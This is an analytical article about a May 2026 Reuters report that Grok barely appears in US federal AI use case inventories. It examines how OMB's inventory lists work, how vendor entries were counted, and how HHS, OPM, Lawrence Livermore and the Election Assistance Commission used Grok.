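# Grok in US federal agencies: the May 2026 Reuters finding and the records behind it

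## How the US government records its use of AI

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, hardly appears in the US government's public records of how its agencies used AI in 2025. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (21 May 2026) that, of more than 400 entries that name a vendor, three involve xAI or Grok and 234 involve technology based on OpenAI's models.

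xAI builds large language models, the kind of AI that writes text or computer code in answer to a request, and it sells them under the name Grok. The main rivals are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic and Copilot from Microsoft, which Reuters counts with OpenAI because it runs on OpenAI's models. Since February 2026 xAI has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Reuters treated the low numbers as a reason to doubt what SpaceX was promising investors ahead of its stock-market listing.

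The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, writes the rules by which agencies report their use of AI and compiles the results. The General Services Administration (GSA) is the government's central procurement arm. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025), GSA announced an agreement on 25 September 2025 under which any federal agency could buy Grok. The agreement does not show whether any agency adopted Grok, so evidence of adoption has to come from the records that OMB compiles.

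### The law and the timetable

The records behind the Reuters finding are the AI use case inventories, yearly lists that nearly every federal agency must produce. President Trump introduced the requirement in Executive Order 13960 of 3 December 2020. Congress made it law in 2022 through the Advancing American AI Act, which passed as part of the annual defence authorisation law. The Office of Management and Budget kept the requirement in memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025, and its director issues the reporting instructions.

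The early inventories were not much use. *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, an article from the federal technology news site FedScoop, describes them as full of inconsistencies and delays, with some errors. The 2024 inventory was better. It was the first that OMB posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data, where anyone could compare agencies in a single file.

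OMB first told agencies to submit their 2025 inventories by 4 November and publish them by 2 December. A 43-day government shutdown followed, and OMB's final instructions, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, moved the dates to 22 December 2025 for submission and 28 January 2026 for publication on each agency's own website. OMB released its government-wide compilation in April 2026.

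Agencies had only 88 days between GSA's announcement of the Grok agreement and the deadline for reporting to OMB, and the shutdown took up about half of them. Some agencies had prepared part of their reports before the announcement. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a small body that rules on disputes over workplace safety citations, dated its list of commercial AI products 21 August 2025, five weeks before the agreement.

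Other agencies finished late or kept revising their inventories. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its file on 10 February 2026 and was still posting new versions in April and May, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*. OMB encourages such updates, so the 2025 inventory has no single cut-off date. If a product is missing from an agency's entries, the agency may not use it or may not have started using it until after staff filled in the form.

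### What counts as one use

The inventory counts AI use cases. OMB defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. The count therefore depends on the number of purposes, not the number of people, contracts or pieces of software.

In the inventory that GSA published for its own operations, the number of entries for a project does not indicate how widely it is used. One entry covers GSAi, a chatbot for staff across the agency, and another covers software that sends help-desk tickets to the right team. ASSIST, a system that GSA uses in its contracting work, has four entries: a help chatbot, a search tool, a data-entry tool and a document sorter. All four were still in development or acquisition. ASSIST therefore has four times as many entries as GSAi, although GSA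 staff were using GSAi and could not yet use the ASSIST tools.

Agencies must also assign one of four stages to each use case they describe individually. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' register built from OMB's file, lists the number of entries at each stage.

| Stage | What it means | Entries for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is developing or acquiring the AI | 1,479 |
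| Pilot | The AI runs only in a limited test | 440 |
| Deployed | The agency has authorised the AI for its work or is using it | 1,040 |
| Retired | The use was in the previous year's inventory and has since ended | 314 |

These figures add up to 3,273, which is 338 short of the full list of 3,611, probably because agencies left the stage blank for some entries. The first two stages account for 1,919 of the 3,273, or 59%. This fits an analysis from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts nearly 60% of the entries with deployment information in those two stages.

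Most entries in the inventory describe AI that agencies are building, buying or trying out. OMB applies the term "deployed" to AI that is "actively authorized or utilized", so an agency can correctly report a tool as deployed once it has cleared the tool for use, even if few employees have opened it.

### Two lists

OMB considered that by 2025 so much office software contained AI that it was impractical to describe every instance separately. The law did not allow agencies to leave such software out, so OMB split the reporting into two lists, one for everyday uses of commercial products and one for everything else.

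The commercial-product list has 20 standard headings, including generating first drafts of documents, summarising a long report, generating code, transcribing meetings and sorting incoming email. Some cover more everyday tasks, such as planning a travel route with a map application or unlocking a phone by facial recognition. An agency with the same use in many offices can report it once.

OSHRC's completed form, *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), has a row for each of the 20 headings, with a yes or no, the product's name, and a range for the estimated number of licences or users. OSHRC answered yes to five, including editing images (Microsoft 365 apps) and booking travel (SAP Concur), and gave a range of 1–100 for each. The form also gives examples of commercial products beside each heading: ChatGPT and Gemini for first drafts, for instance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity for summaries. Grok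 is not among the examples for any heading.

Because the headings describe tasks, a single product can fill many rows. The US International Trade Commission, which investigates trade disputes, reported 11 everyday uses in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026). Microsoft 365 Copilot appears in nine of them, from sorting email to generating code, each with 1–100 users. The same 100 or fewer people could account for all nine. If a large department gave thousands of employees a chatbot only for drafting, that would fill one row.

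Agencies describe each remaining use case in its own entry on the individual list, using a much longer form. They give its name, the responsible office, its stage, a topic area and the type of AI. They also explain in their own words what problem the AI should solve, what benefits they expect and what the system produces. Other questions cover the data behind the system, personal information, custom code and security authorisation.

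The question on this form that matters most for Grok is whether the agency bought the system from a vendor, had it developed under contract, or built it in-house. Agencies enter the vendor's name in a free-text box beside it, "if applicable". Brookings found that most of the 2025 entries give no details about how the AI was developed, which limits any count by vendor. OMB provided no separate box for the underlying model, so a contractor's product that runs on another company's model may appear under the contractor's name alone. OMB also did not ask for the number of users on this list, so the only figures for scale are the broad ranges on the commercial-product list.

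OMB said that agencies "may" report everyday uses collectively, but some described them individually. GSA, for example, has a separate file for commercial products, but its individual list includes Gemini for Google Workspace, the assistant built into Google's office software. Agencies must always list "high-impact" uses individually, even when the product is off the shelf. OMB applies that label to uses in which AI serves as a principal basis for a decision with serious consequences for people's rights or safety.

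The word "consolidated" has two meanings in these records. OMB's compilation of all the agencies' inventories is consolidated in the ordinary sense, because it merges many files into one. But OMB also uses the name "Consolidated AI Use Case Reporting" for the everyday commercial uses that an agency reports together. Agencies use the word in this second sense too. EPA posts a "2025 AI Use Case Inventory" and a "2025 Consolidated AI Use Case Report" as separate files. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) links separately to "Individual Use Cases" and "Consolidated Use Cases". The Energy Department's "Consolidated Use Case Inventory" is a spreadsheet of estimated licence counts. In a news story, "consolidated inventory" could therefore refer to either the whole government's record or only the part about everyday office tools. "Commercial-product list" and "individual list" are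 clearer names for the two parts of an agency's reporting.

### What agencies leave out

The inventory's largest gap is military use. The Defense Department and the intelligence community do not report to it, so the Pentagon's use of Grok would not appear there, however large. Civilian agencies also leave out any AI that forms part of a national security system.

They also leave out most basic and applied research. OMB makes exceptions where the research aims to develop an AI application for the agency's own use, where the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or where the agency has approved moving it into operations. These exceptions are hard to apply in practice. For example, whether a physicist's use of a language model in an experiment at a government laboratory should be included can depend on what the experiment is for. OMB told agencies to err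 on the side of including a use case when they were unsure.

Agencies report some other uses to OMB but withhold them from the public. They may withhold a use if disclosing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, for instance if it falls under a Freedom of Information Act exemption. OMB does not let them withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or because the public never deals with it directly. If only some details are sensitive, the agency should publish the rest. AI Analytics found only 24 withheld entries in the 2025 file, 15 of them from NASA, so formal withholding could not have hidden many uses.

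Some uses of AI may be missing from the inventories because agencies report their own, and Brookings found that some offices were unsure what to include and in how much detail. Brookings also notes that the inventories do not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Musk. DOGE promoted Grok inside government, and any use its staff made of the chatbot could have gone unrecorded.

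The Small Business Administration (SBA) posted its first AI inventory in March 2026, two months after the deadline, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). In September its inspector general reported that the inventory omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. SBA managers told the inspector general that the project was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. Pilots belong in the inventory whether or not they are high-impact, so that argument would not have excused the omission. The inspector general recommended that SBA set up a process for collecting use cases from across the agency, which suggests that the gap came from disorganisation at least as much as from any wish to conceal.

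### The totals, and how fast they grew

The individual list for 2025 has 3,611 entries. Five agencies account for just over half of them: the Department of Health and Human Services with 447, NASA with 425, Veterans Affairs with 367, Energy with 340 and Justice with 314.

News reports disagree about the size of this increase. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 105%, FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%, and Brookings gives 69%. All three use the same 2025 figure but differ on the 2024 figure.

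OMB released the 2024 inventory in mid-December 2024, before all agencies had submitted their entries. Werner (2024), in *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, reported 1,757 entries from 37 agencies. OMB then added late submissions, and by 23 January 2025 its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had 2,133 entries from 41 agencies. The newer total of 3,611 is 105.5% higher than the first 2024 total and 69.3% higher than the second. The growth figures differ only because they start from different 2024 totals, and about 70% is the better figure because it compares two full inventories. Some coverage mixed the two. Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, gives 2,133 as the earlier figure but says that the total more than doubled.

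The 2025 total does not seem to have risen in the same way. It was still 3,611 when AI Analytics rebuilt its register from OMB's file on 20 August 2026.

Reports also differ on how many agencies took part. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted, while Brookings and AI Analytics count 41. The difference is probably 15 agencies that had only everyday commercial products to report, and so added nothing to the individual list. USITC, for example, submitted a return but found no use cases beyond its 11 rows of office software. OMB has not confirmed this explanation, but it fits how the two lists work.

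It is harder to say how much of the 70% increase reflects greater use of AI, because at least one agency, NASA, also changed what it reported. NASA listed 18 use cases for 2024 and 425 for 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed in any major way. NASA had begun to include research and development projects that it had previously left out, after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission.

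That paperwork decision added 407 entries, out of a government-wide increase of 1,478. Without NASA, the increase would be 51% instead of 69%. The new entries also made science the most common topic in the inventory. The Energy Department's total rose too, from 79 to 340. FedScoop gives no cause for that rise, but an earlier jump at the department, in 2023, followed a clarification of what counted as research and development.

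The new commercial-product list may have lowered the count. An agency that had once described its office chatbots one by one could now take them off the individual list, which would reduce its total even if its use of AI stayed the same or grew. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, was asked whether the overall rise came from better reporting or from new uses. She told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." A vendor's share of all 3,611 entries would mean little, because a few hundred research projects can enter the total in one year without any agency changing what it buys.

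As of early December 2026, no OMB instructions for the 2026 inventory have become public. OMB may have issued them privately, as it did in June 2025, when it circulated its first guidance for that year's inventory within government and outsiders learned the contents because FedScoop obtained a copy. NASA's *AI Inventory* states that the agency has submitted an updated inventory "for 2026", but that could equally mean the 2025 inventory, which agencies published in 2026. The 2025 inventory therefore remains the latest government-wide record, and it cannot show which civilian agencies started or stopped using Grok later in 2026.

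## What Reuters counted

Reuters based its finding on a count of the entries in the 2025 inventory that named each AI company, and on interviews with seven federal employees and three contracting experts. OMB, which had compiled the inventory, did not respond to requests for comment, and xAI did not answer detailed questions about Grok's use in government, so neither disputed the article's figures.

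Ten people are too few to represent dozens of agencies, so the comparison between Grok and its rivals across the civilian government depends on Reuters' count. The ten accounts are useful mainly as a check on the records, and they were consistent with them. For example, three information-technology professionals at the Agriculture Department said they were not aware of anyone using Grok there, although the department was sponsoring xAI's application for a security approval.

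### The figures

Reuters found more than 400 entries that name a specific vendor, and it gave totals for four groups of products.

| Product | Entries | Share, if the total were exactly 400 | Entries for each Grok entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology based on OpenAI's models, including ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and Microsoft Copilot | 234 | 58.5% | 78 |
| Gemini and other products of Alphabet, Google's parent company | 33 | 8.25% | 11 |
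| Anthropic's Claude | 26 | 6.5% | 8.7 |
| xAI or Grok | 3 | 0.75% | 1 |

Because the total is "more than 400", each percentage is an upper bound. If the total were 450, for instance, Grok's share would be 0.67% and that of the OpenAI-based products would be 52%. The ratios in the last column do not depend on the total, so they are safer to quote.

The four groups add up to 296, so more than 100 entries name only other suppliers. The returns of two small agencies suggest who some of these suppliers are. OSHRC listed SAP Concur for booking travel and CrowdStrike for security, and USITC listed Meltwater, a media-monitoring service, for news. Grok does not compete with any of these products, so its share of the 400 entries slightly understates its position among chatbots. Its share of the 296 is about 1%.

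Alphabet's count of 33 may also include products that are not chatbots, since Reuters counted "other Alphabet products" along with Gemini. OMB's form gives Google Maps as an example of AI for planning travel routes.

### Two sets of three

The 400 entries appear to be only those on the commercial-product list that name a vendor. The whole inventory is much larger, with 3,611 entries on the individual list alone.

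Reuters did not name the list and used the ambiguous phrase "consolidated inventory records", but two details suggest it meant the commercial-product list. It then described a "second part" of the inventory, about more ambitious applications with fewer users, which matches the individual list. It also wrote that the data typically show how many employees use a tool, and OMB asked for that only on the commercial-product list.

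The Grok entries support this reading. FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure* reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had listed "xAI gov" under two of the standard headings, and that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had added Grok to its disclosure. Reuters named the same two agencies when it described Grok's everyday uses. Two entries from HHS and one from OPM would make the three in the headline count.

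Reuters found three more references to Grok in the second part of the inventory. They describe limited tests at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and at the Election Assistance Commission, a small agency that helps states run elections. OpenAI and Microsoft together accounted for 140 use cases in that part. These three Grok references must be separate from the earlier three, because Grok's total would have been six if the 400 had covered both parts.

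Across both lists, Grok has six references, against 374 for OpenAI and Microsoft, a ratio of about 62 to 1. The 374 is a rough total because Reuters counted technology based on OpenAI's models in the first list but counted the two companies together in the second, which could include Microsoft products unrelated to OpenAI.

Reuters did not report how many entries on the individual list name a vendor, but figures from Brookings allow an estimate. A little over 1,600 entries describe how the AI was developed, and contractors were involved in around 63% of those, or roughly 1,000. The 140 entries for OpenAI and Microsoft would be about 14% of that total, and Grok's three about 0.3%. Many of the roughly 1,000 entries must involve other kinds of AI, such as image recognition or fraud detection, for which no agency would consider a chatbot.

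### Nine entries from one small agency

A single entry can represent very little. The US International Trade Commission's return lists Microsoft 365 Copilot in nine rows, which count as nine OpenAI-based entries by Reuters' method. This one small agency therefore has three times as many entries for Copilot as the whole civilian government has for Grok in the headline count. Each row gives a range of 1–100 users, so adding them up could give as many as 900 users for a group that might number fewer than 100.

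Twenty-six agencies that filled in the form as USITC did would produce exactly 234 entries. If the same staff at each agency used Copilot for all nine tasks, there could be as few as 26 users in total or as many as 2,600.

Counting purposes favours general-purpose assistants, because they can be listed under many headings, but Grok is one too. HHS could have listed it for summarising reports or generating code, but listed it only for drafting and social media posts.

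Some separate evidence on scale comes from Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management. He said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of "CFO Act agencies", the large departments and agencies that must by law have a chief financial officer, had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. He gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini as examples, FedScoop reported. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, counts 23 such agencies outside the Defense Department, so by Ueland's figure at least 18 agencies had deployed chatbots to at least 180,000 employees in total.

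Ueland's statement makes it unlikely that the rivals' lead comes mostly from tiny agencies ticking many boxes, though access is not the same as use and he did not present his three names as a complete list.

### What could distort the count

An error that affects all vendors in the same proportion changes their totals but not the ratios between them. Closing a gap of 78 to 1 would take a large error that undercounted Grok in particular or overcounted its rivals.

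The most obvious weakness in the count is that, as Reuters noted, agencies in many cases left out the specific AI service. On the commercial-product list, though, the number of missing entries is limited. If all 56 agencies that submitted returns had used each of the 20 headings once, the list would have 1,120 rows. More than 400 of those name a vendor, which leaves at most about 720. If Grok had the same share of these as it has of the named entries, it would gain about five. If the other products gained none, Grok would need 23 more entries to match Claude and 231, nearly a third of the remaining rows, to match the OpenAI-based products.

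The number of blanks is far below even 720, because that figure includes every heading for which an agency had no use to report. OSHRC alone answered no to 15 headings. Some large departments may have reported the same heading for several offices, which would raise the upper limit, but Grok's share of the blanks would still have to be much larger than its share of the named entries.

The individual list has more gaps: about 2,000 of its 3,611 entries give no details about development. The list refers to Grok three times. Even if all three references are in the roughly 1,600 entries that do give details, the same rate in the other 2,000 would add only about four more.

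The commercial examples on OMB's form, which include ChatGPT and Gemini, may also have made employees more likely to remember and report those products. But the examples omit both Grok and Claude, and agencies still listed Claude in 26 entries.

The examples can also mislead anyone who searches the files by keyword. "ChatGPT" appears in three rows of the form that OSHRC completed, and OSHRC answered no to all three. Google products appear among the examples for six headings, so a search that counted the examples would produce 36 hits for Google from just six such forms. Reuters found only 33 across the government, which suggests that it did not count the examples, or at least not many of them.

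Some entries name more than one supplier, such as an OSHRC entry that lists both Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike. Reuters did not explain how it counted these entries. If it counted them once for each company, the totals overlap a little, but that would not have lowered Grok's count.

Agencies also differed on what counted as a use case. Valerie Wirtschafter warned Reuters about this, and her study for Brookings gives examples. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Some listed the same tool several times for different offices. Earlier inventories had the same problem, and after reviewing them, GAO recommended that 15 agencies add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance.

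Repeated listing probably inflates the lead of the OpenAI-based products, because an agency can repeat only a tool that it has. Counting agencies instead of entries would remove most of this effect. If each agency that listed OpenAI-based products had nine entries for them, as USITC did, the 234 entries would come from 26 agencies, compared with two for Grok. The ratio would fall from 78:1 to 13:1. Even if each had listed an OpenAI-based product under all 20 headings, the entries would still come from 12 agencies.

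Claude's lead over Grok is less certain when measured by the number of agencies using each. Government Executive counted 25 uses of Claude in the 2025 inventory and reported that most came from the State Department and HHS. If Reuters' 26 entries are similarly distributed, only slightly more agencies may have used Claude than Grok.

### Whether Copilot belongs with OpenAI

Reuters counted Copilot as OpenAI technology, a choice that affects the headline comparison more than any other. This is reasonable for measuring whose models agencies use, but less so for measuring which AI company they chose. An agency that adds Copilot to its Microsoft software is buying from Microsoft and may not have compared OpenAI with xAI at all.

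Government Executive counted 102 uses of some version of Copilot but did not say which list they came from. The article is mostly about the 3,611 entries on the individual list, which suggests that the count came from that list. But the article also describes Claude as a commercial off-the-shelf product, and its count for Claude is only one lower than the count Reuters reported for what appears to be the commercial-product list.

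Both readings are consistent with Reuters' numbers. If the 102 Copilot uses are on the commercial-product list, removing them from the 234 leaves 132 OpenAI-based entries, or 44 for each Grok entry. If they are on the individual list, removing them from the 140 leaves 38, or about 13 for each Grok reference. Government Executive gave no figure for Grok, so its tally supports the larger numbers in Reuters' comparison but can't be used to check the Grok count.

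Even if OpenAI and Microsoft are left out, Grok still has fewer entries than Claude or Alphabet's products. But those gaps are smaller and, for the reasons above, easier to question.

### Uses of Grok that the count missed

Some uses of Grok are missing from the inventory. HHS runs RealFood.gov, a website about diet that tells visitors to ask AI their health questions and links directly to Grok. FedScoop found that the department's inventory did not include this use. In early March 2026, the Treasury Department said its software engineers were testing Grok, but Reuters' account of the Grok entries does not mention Treasury. DOGE also told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok before the department had approved it, and an agency is unlikely to list a tool it has not approved.

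Adding one entry for each of these would raise Grok's references across both lists from six to nine, the number that USITC alone reported for Copilot. Including them could increase the number of users much more, particularly if DOGE's staff used Grok heavily, but it could hardly close the gap in the number of listed purposes.

Shared services hide some uses of every company's models. GSA runs USAi.gov, which lets other agencies give their staff a chatbot and connect their own software to a "suite of curated models". The description in GSA's published table does not name the companies that made the models. An agency's staff could therefore use a company's model through such a service without the company's name appearing anywhere in the inventory.

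Wirtschafter answered doubts about the data by telling Reuters that no fuller record exists of AI use outside the military and the intelligence agencies. That would be a weak defence if the gap were small, but OpenAI's technology has 234 entries against three, so it would still have a clear lead in the civilian government even if the data contained a great many mistakes. Repeated entries and the treatment of Copilot could shrink that lead considerably, though blank answers and the known omissions could not plausibly remove it.

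### Eighty-eight days

The timing of the inventory is a more serious problem for Reuters' interpretation. Reuters called Grok a "flop" with the government and noted that agencies had been able to buy it for eight months, but the records cover a much shorter period. The deadline for reporting to OMB came 88 days after GSA announced the Grok deal. The government was shut down for 43 of those days, which left 45 days of normal business, including weekends and holidays. Under the original deadline of 4 November, agencies would have had 40 days, most of them during the shutdown.

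Few agencies can buy a new AI product, complete a security review and give staff access in 45 days. Brookings describes purchasing rules and security authorisations as common obstacles to federal use of AI. Almost any product that went on sale in late September would probably have had a low count in December 2025, whether or not agencies liked it.

The individual list should reflect some early interest in Grok, because OMB told agencies to include AI they were still acquiring or developing. Reuters found no mention of Grok in the 1,479 entries at that stage. All three references to it were in entries for pilots. This is evidence against a large number of purchases in progress, but it is not conclusive, because OMB did not require every field for every entry and an agency still choosing a product may have no vendor to name.

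Agencies could also add Grok after the deadline, as OPM did in early March 2026. FedScoop reported that OPM gave the first quarter of 2026 as the start of its use. One of the three entries in Reuters' headline count therefore seems to describe use that began after the 2025 reports were due. The other two entries on the commercial-product list are both from HHS.

OPM removed Claude in the same update, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Other agencies may also have removed it before OMB last updated its compilation on 14 April. If so, Reuters' 26 entries understate how widely agencies were using Claude in late 2025.

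By 14 April, 201 days had passed since the Grok deal, enough time for more agencies to adopt the chatbot and add it to their files. But OMB only encouraged such updates, and many agencies had little reason to reopen a finished report. The inventory is good evidence that Grok had barely entered civilian agencies by the end of 2025, but much weaker evidence that agencies had tried it and turned it down.

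## The four agencies that listed Grok

Grok's six references come from only four agencies: two large civilian employers, a nuclear weapons laboratory and a small election commission.

### Health and Human Services

HHS listed Grok as "xAI gov", presumably the version xAI sells to governments, under two headings on its commercial-product list. One covers first drafts of documents, briefings and communication materials, and the other covers scheduling and managing social media posts.

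Those descriptions are OMB's standard wording, so the entries do not show which offices used Grok or what they wrote with it. The social media heading could cover both an employee who asked Grok to polish a post and an office that ran its accounts through it.

The form has no box for a stage or a start date. The HHS inventory page gives its last review date as 29 January 2026, one day after the publication deadline, so the department had probably begun using Grok by then. Neither FedScoop nor Reuters reported the range of licences or users that HHS gave for xAI gov.

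HHS described several uses of rival products in some detail on its individual list but did not name xAI. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reports that the department's Office for Civil Rights was testing ChatGPT for explaining legal concepts in plain language and finding patterns in court rulings on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was testing Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches many sources and writes a report. Its entry cited an internal study in which 94% of requests produced successful, high-quality reports. HHS published nothing comparable about Grok's performance.

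xAI's absence from the individual list is fairly good evidence that HHS had no specialised use for it, but HHS left many fields blank. For example, it named no vendor for a planned system to verify the identity of adults who apply to sponsor unaccompanied migrant children.

HHS staff also had access to other chatbots. The department made ChatGPT available to all its workers and added Claude two months later, FedScoop reported, citing an internal announcement. Jim O'Neill, then the deputy secretary, encouraged staff to use either one or to "ask both and compare the responses". The *March 2026 DIS Newsletter* (2026), a cybersecurity newsletter for staff at the Indian Health Service, which is part of HHS, linked to ChatGPT and Gemini. This fits the impression that Grok was a secondary tool at HHS, though one newsletter is weak evidence about a whole department.

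The department's most visible use of Grok, the link on RealFood.gov, may have involved the public more than its own employees. Even a complete entry on the commercial-product list would have shown little about the scale of that use, because the form has no field for website visitors.

HHS did not reply when Reuters asked about its use of AI, and it does not appear to have commented publicly on Grok since.

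### The Office of Personnel Management

Only OPM, of the four, explicitly reported Grok as in production, meaning in regular use rather than on trial. It added the chatbot to its public inventory in early March 2026 and gave the first quarter of 2026 as the date of "first production use".

OPM spokeswoman McLaurine Pinover confirmed to FedScoop that the agency meant the first quarter of the calendar year, so it began regular use of Grok between January and early March 2026. If it had meant the fiscal year, the start would have fallen between October and December 2025, within the year that the inventory covers.

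A 2025 inventory could include an entry for 2026 because OPM keeps a running list, as OMB encourages. On the inventory's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, OPM describes the scope as "current and planned" uses.

In the same update, OPM added OpenAI's Codex and removed Claude because of the ban on Anthropic's products. Pinover denied that Grok was Claude's replacement and said that work on both Grok and Codex was "already underway". The entries for Claude and Grok make her account plausible. OPM had listed Claude for summaries, drafting and decision support, but only in a "sandbox", a closed environment for trying out software, and said it was still in the first steps of introducing it. Grok was already in production when OPM listed it, and OPM would have had to move very fast to get it there in the few days after the ban.

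OPM's dates need some caution, however. It gave the same quarter for the first production use of Codex, although it listed Codex as still in a sandbox. Either the Codex date was planned rather than actual, or OPM used the field loosely. Grok's entry has no such contradiction, but it comes from the same file.

The update also included Google Maps, Waze, the Apple iPhone and other familiar products, all with start dates before 2026. OPM was evidently adding products it had failed to list earlier. It did not give Grok a start date before 2026, which is further reason to think regular use began that year.

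OPM does not use the standard format for its inventory. It labeled Grok and Codex "low-impact" and some other tools "medium-impact", but OMB's rules define neither term. OMB asks only whether a use is high-impact. The "low-impact" label therefore reflects OPM's own judgment that little could go wrong, and does not show that Grok passed a particular test. Pinover told FedScoop that OPM planned to change the format and the risk labels.

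It is also unclear what OPM staff do with Grok. Reuters described OPM's and HHS's uses together as low-level tasks, such as writing first drafts or posting to social media. Those two examples match the two HHS headings, so they may describe only HHS's uses.

An OPM spokesperson told Reuters that Microsoft Copilot was the AI tool the agency's staff used most. OPM wrote in its AI strategy that it had provided AI assistants to "all knowledge workers". By September 2026, more than 70% of its personnel were using large language models and the agency had access to four AI tools, according to *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026). The 70% figure covers all language models, so it doesn't show how many staff used Grok.

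OPM's more recent plans centre on OpenAI. Jamison's article covers an expansion of AI use at the agency under OpenAI's new OneGov agreement, one of the government-wide price deals GSA negotiates with suppliers. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) reported that in October the agency launched a trial chatbot that answers questions about public federal workforce data. The chatbot also appears to use OpenAI's technology. OPM may still be using Grok, but it has not announced a wider role for it.

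### Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in California, researches nuclear weapons, energy and materials for the Energy Department. Its Grok pilot is the oldest of the uses with a known start date. According to the department's entry on the individual list, the pilot began at the end of June 2025, almost three months before GSA announced its agreement with xAI, so the laboratory must have obtained Grok another way.

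The entry describes a general assistant that produces answers to questions, summaries, new documents and "general research". Nothing in that description is specific to nuclear science, though the inventory would not cover any use of Grok inside a national security system.

When the department listed the pilot, testing and an assessment of its possible impacts were still in progress. OMB requires answers on those points only for fully deployed, high-impact uses, so the department disclosed more than it had to. The pilot had been running for nearly six months by the 22 December reporting deadline, and the laboratory had still not finished checking the tool, which gives some idea of how long an evaluation can take. An agency that first considered Grok after the September agreement had only half that time before the deadline.

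Claude had a much larger presence than Grok at the laboratory. In July 2025, within weeks of the start of the Grok pilot, Anthropic announced that Livermore was opening Claude to its entire staff. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* puts the number at about 10,000 scientists, researchers and other employees. This is the supplier's figure for people with access, many of whom may never have used Claude. Claude also had a head start, since the Energy Department had bought it in 2024.

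There is no public figure for the number of people in the Grok pilot. DOE publishes estimated licence counts only for its commercial-product list, and all known references to Grok at the department are on the individual list.

The Energy Department did not respond to Reuters in May 2026. In July, its chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, discussed Joulix, the department's set of AI tools for employees, which then offered Claude and Gemini and was due to add OpenAI's models. "We're not probably going to add Grok at this point," she said in FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*, explaining that she had not seen much demand for it. She said of Claude that "everybody wants it".

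Zimmer's remark is the clearest public explanation from any of the four agencies of why it has not adopted Grok more widely, and it concerns demand, not security or the chatbot's behaviour. Demand is a slightly circular test, because employees tend to ask for tools that they or their colleagues already use at work, and the department had given many of them Claude. Still, Grok is a well-known consumer product, and staff who liked it at home could have asked for it. Zimmer also qualified her remark with "probably" and "at this point", which leaves room for wider adoption later.

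Her decision applied to Joulix, so it does not show what happened to the Livermore pilot. FedScoop noted that Livermore was also testing Claude for writing code, as were the Idaho and Pacific Northwest national laboratories. The department's list shows its laboratories testing products separately from the tools headquarters provides, so Livermore may have continued with Grok on its own.

### The Election Assistance Commission

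The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) writes voluntary standards for voting equipment and collects information for the officials who run elections. Reuters found that the commission had deployed Grok "in a limited test or pilot capacity". In May 2026 it told Reuters that its evaluation was "ongoing".

Little else about the test is public. Reuters did not report its purpose or start date. The EAC and Livermore account for the three references on the individual list, but Reuters did not say which has two.

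The commission's procedures help explain why such a small trial appears in a government-wide record. The EAC's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) commits the agency to log "every proposed use" of AI in a central inventory and to complete a checklist before deploying it. A board of senior officials, including the general counsel and the heads of finance and technology, reviews the proposals. An office in a large department could try a chatbot for a few weeks without headquarters hearing of it, but an agency following the EAC's rules would record the same trial. The EAC's entry for Grok may therefore reflect careful record-keeping more than strong interest in the product.

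The plan also suggests why an evaluation might take a long time. In September 2025 the EAC's only dedicated AI employee was its chief AI officer. The commission expected to buy most of its AI tools or get them as features of software it already had. It was also changing its policies to require AI to run in environments authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services. None of this shows that the commission found a fault in Grok.

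There is no evidence that the EAC was testing Grok to answer voters' questions, which would be a much more sensitive use than office work. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Election Administration* (2025) warns election officials that voting dates, hours and locations demand more accuracy than many AI tools can provide.

### How the four compare

| Agency | Where it listed Grok | Reported use | Stage | Start |
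|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS | Commercial-product list, under two headings | First drafts; social media posts | In use; the form asks for no stage | Probably by late January 2026 |
| OPM | Its own non-standard inventory | Low-level tasks, according to Reuters | Production | First quarter of 2026 |
| Lawrence Livermore | Individual list | Answers, summaries, documents, general research | Pilot | End of June 2025 |
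| EAC | Individual list | Not public | Pilot | Not public |

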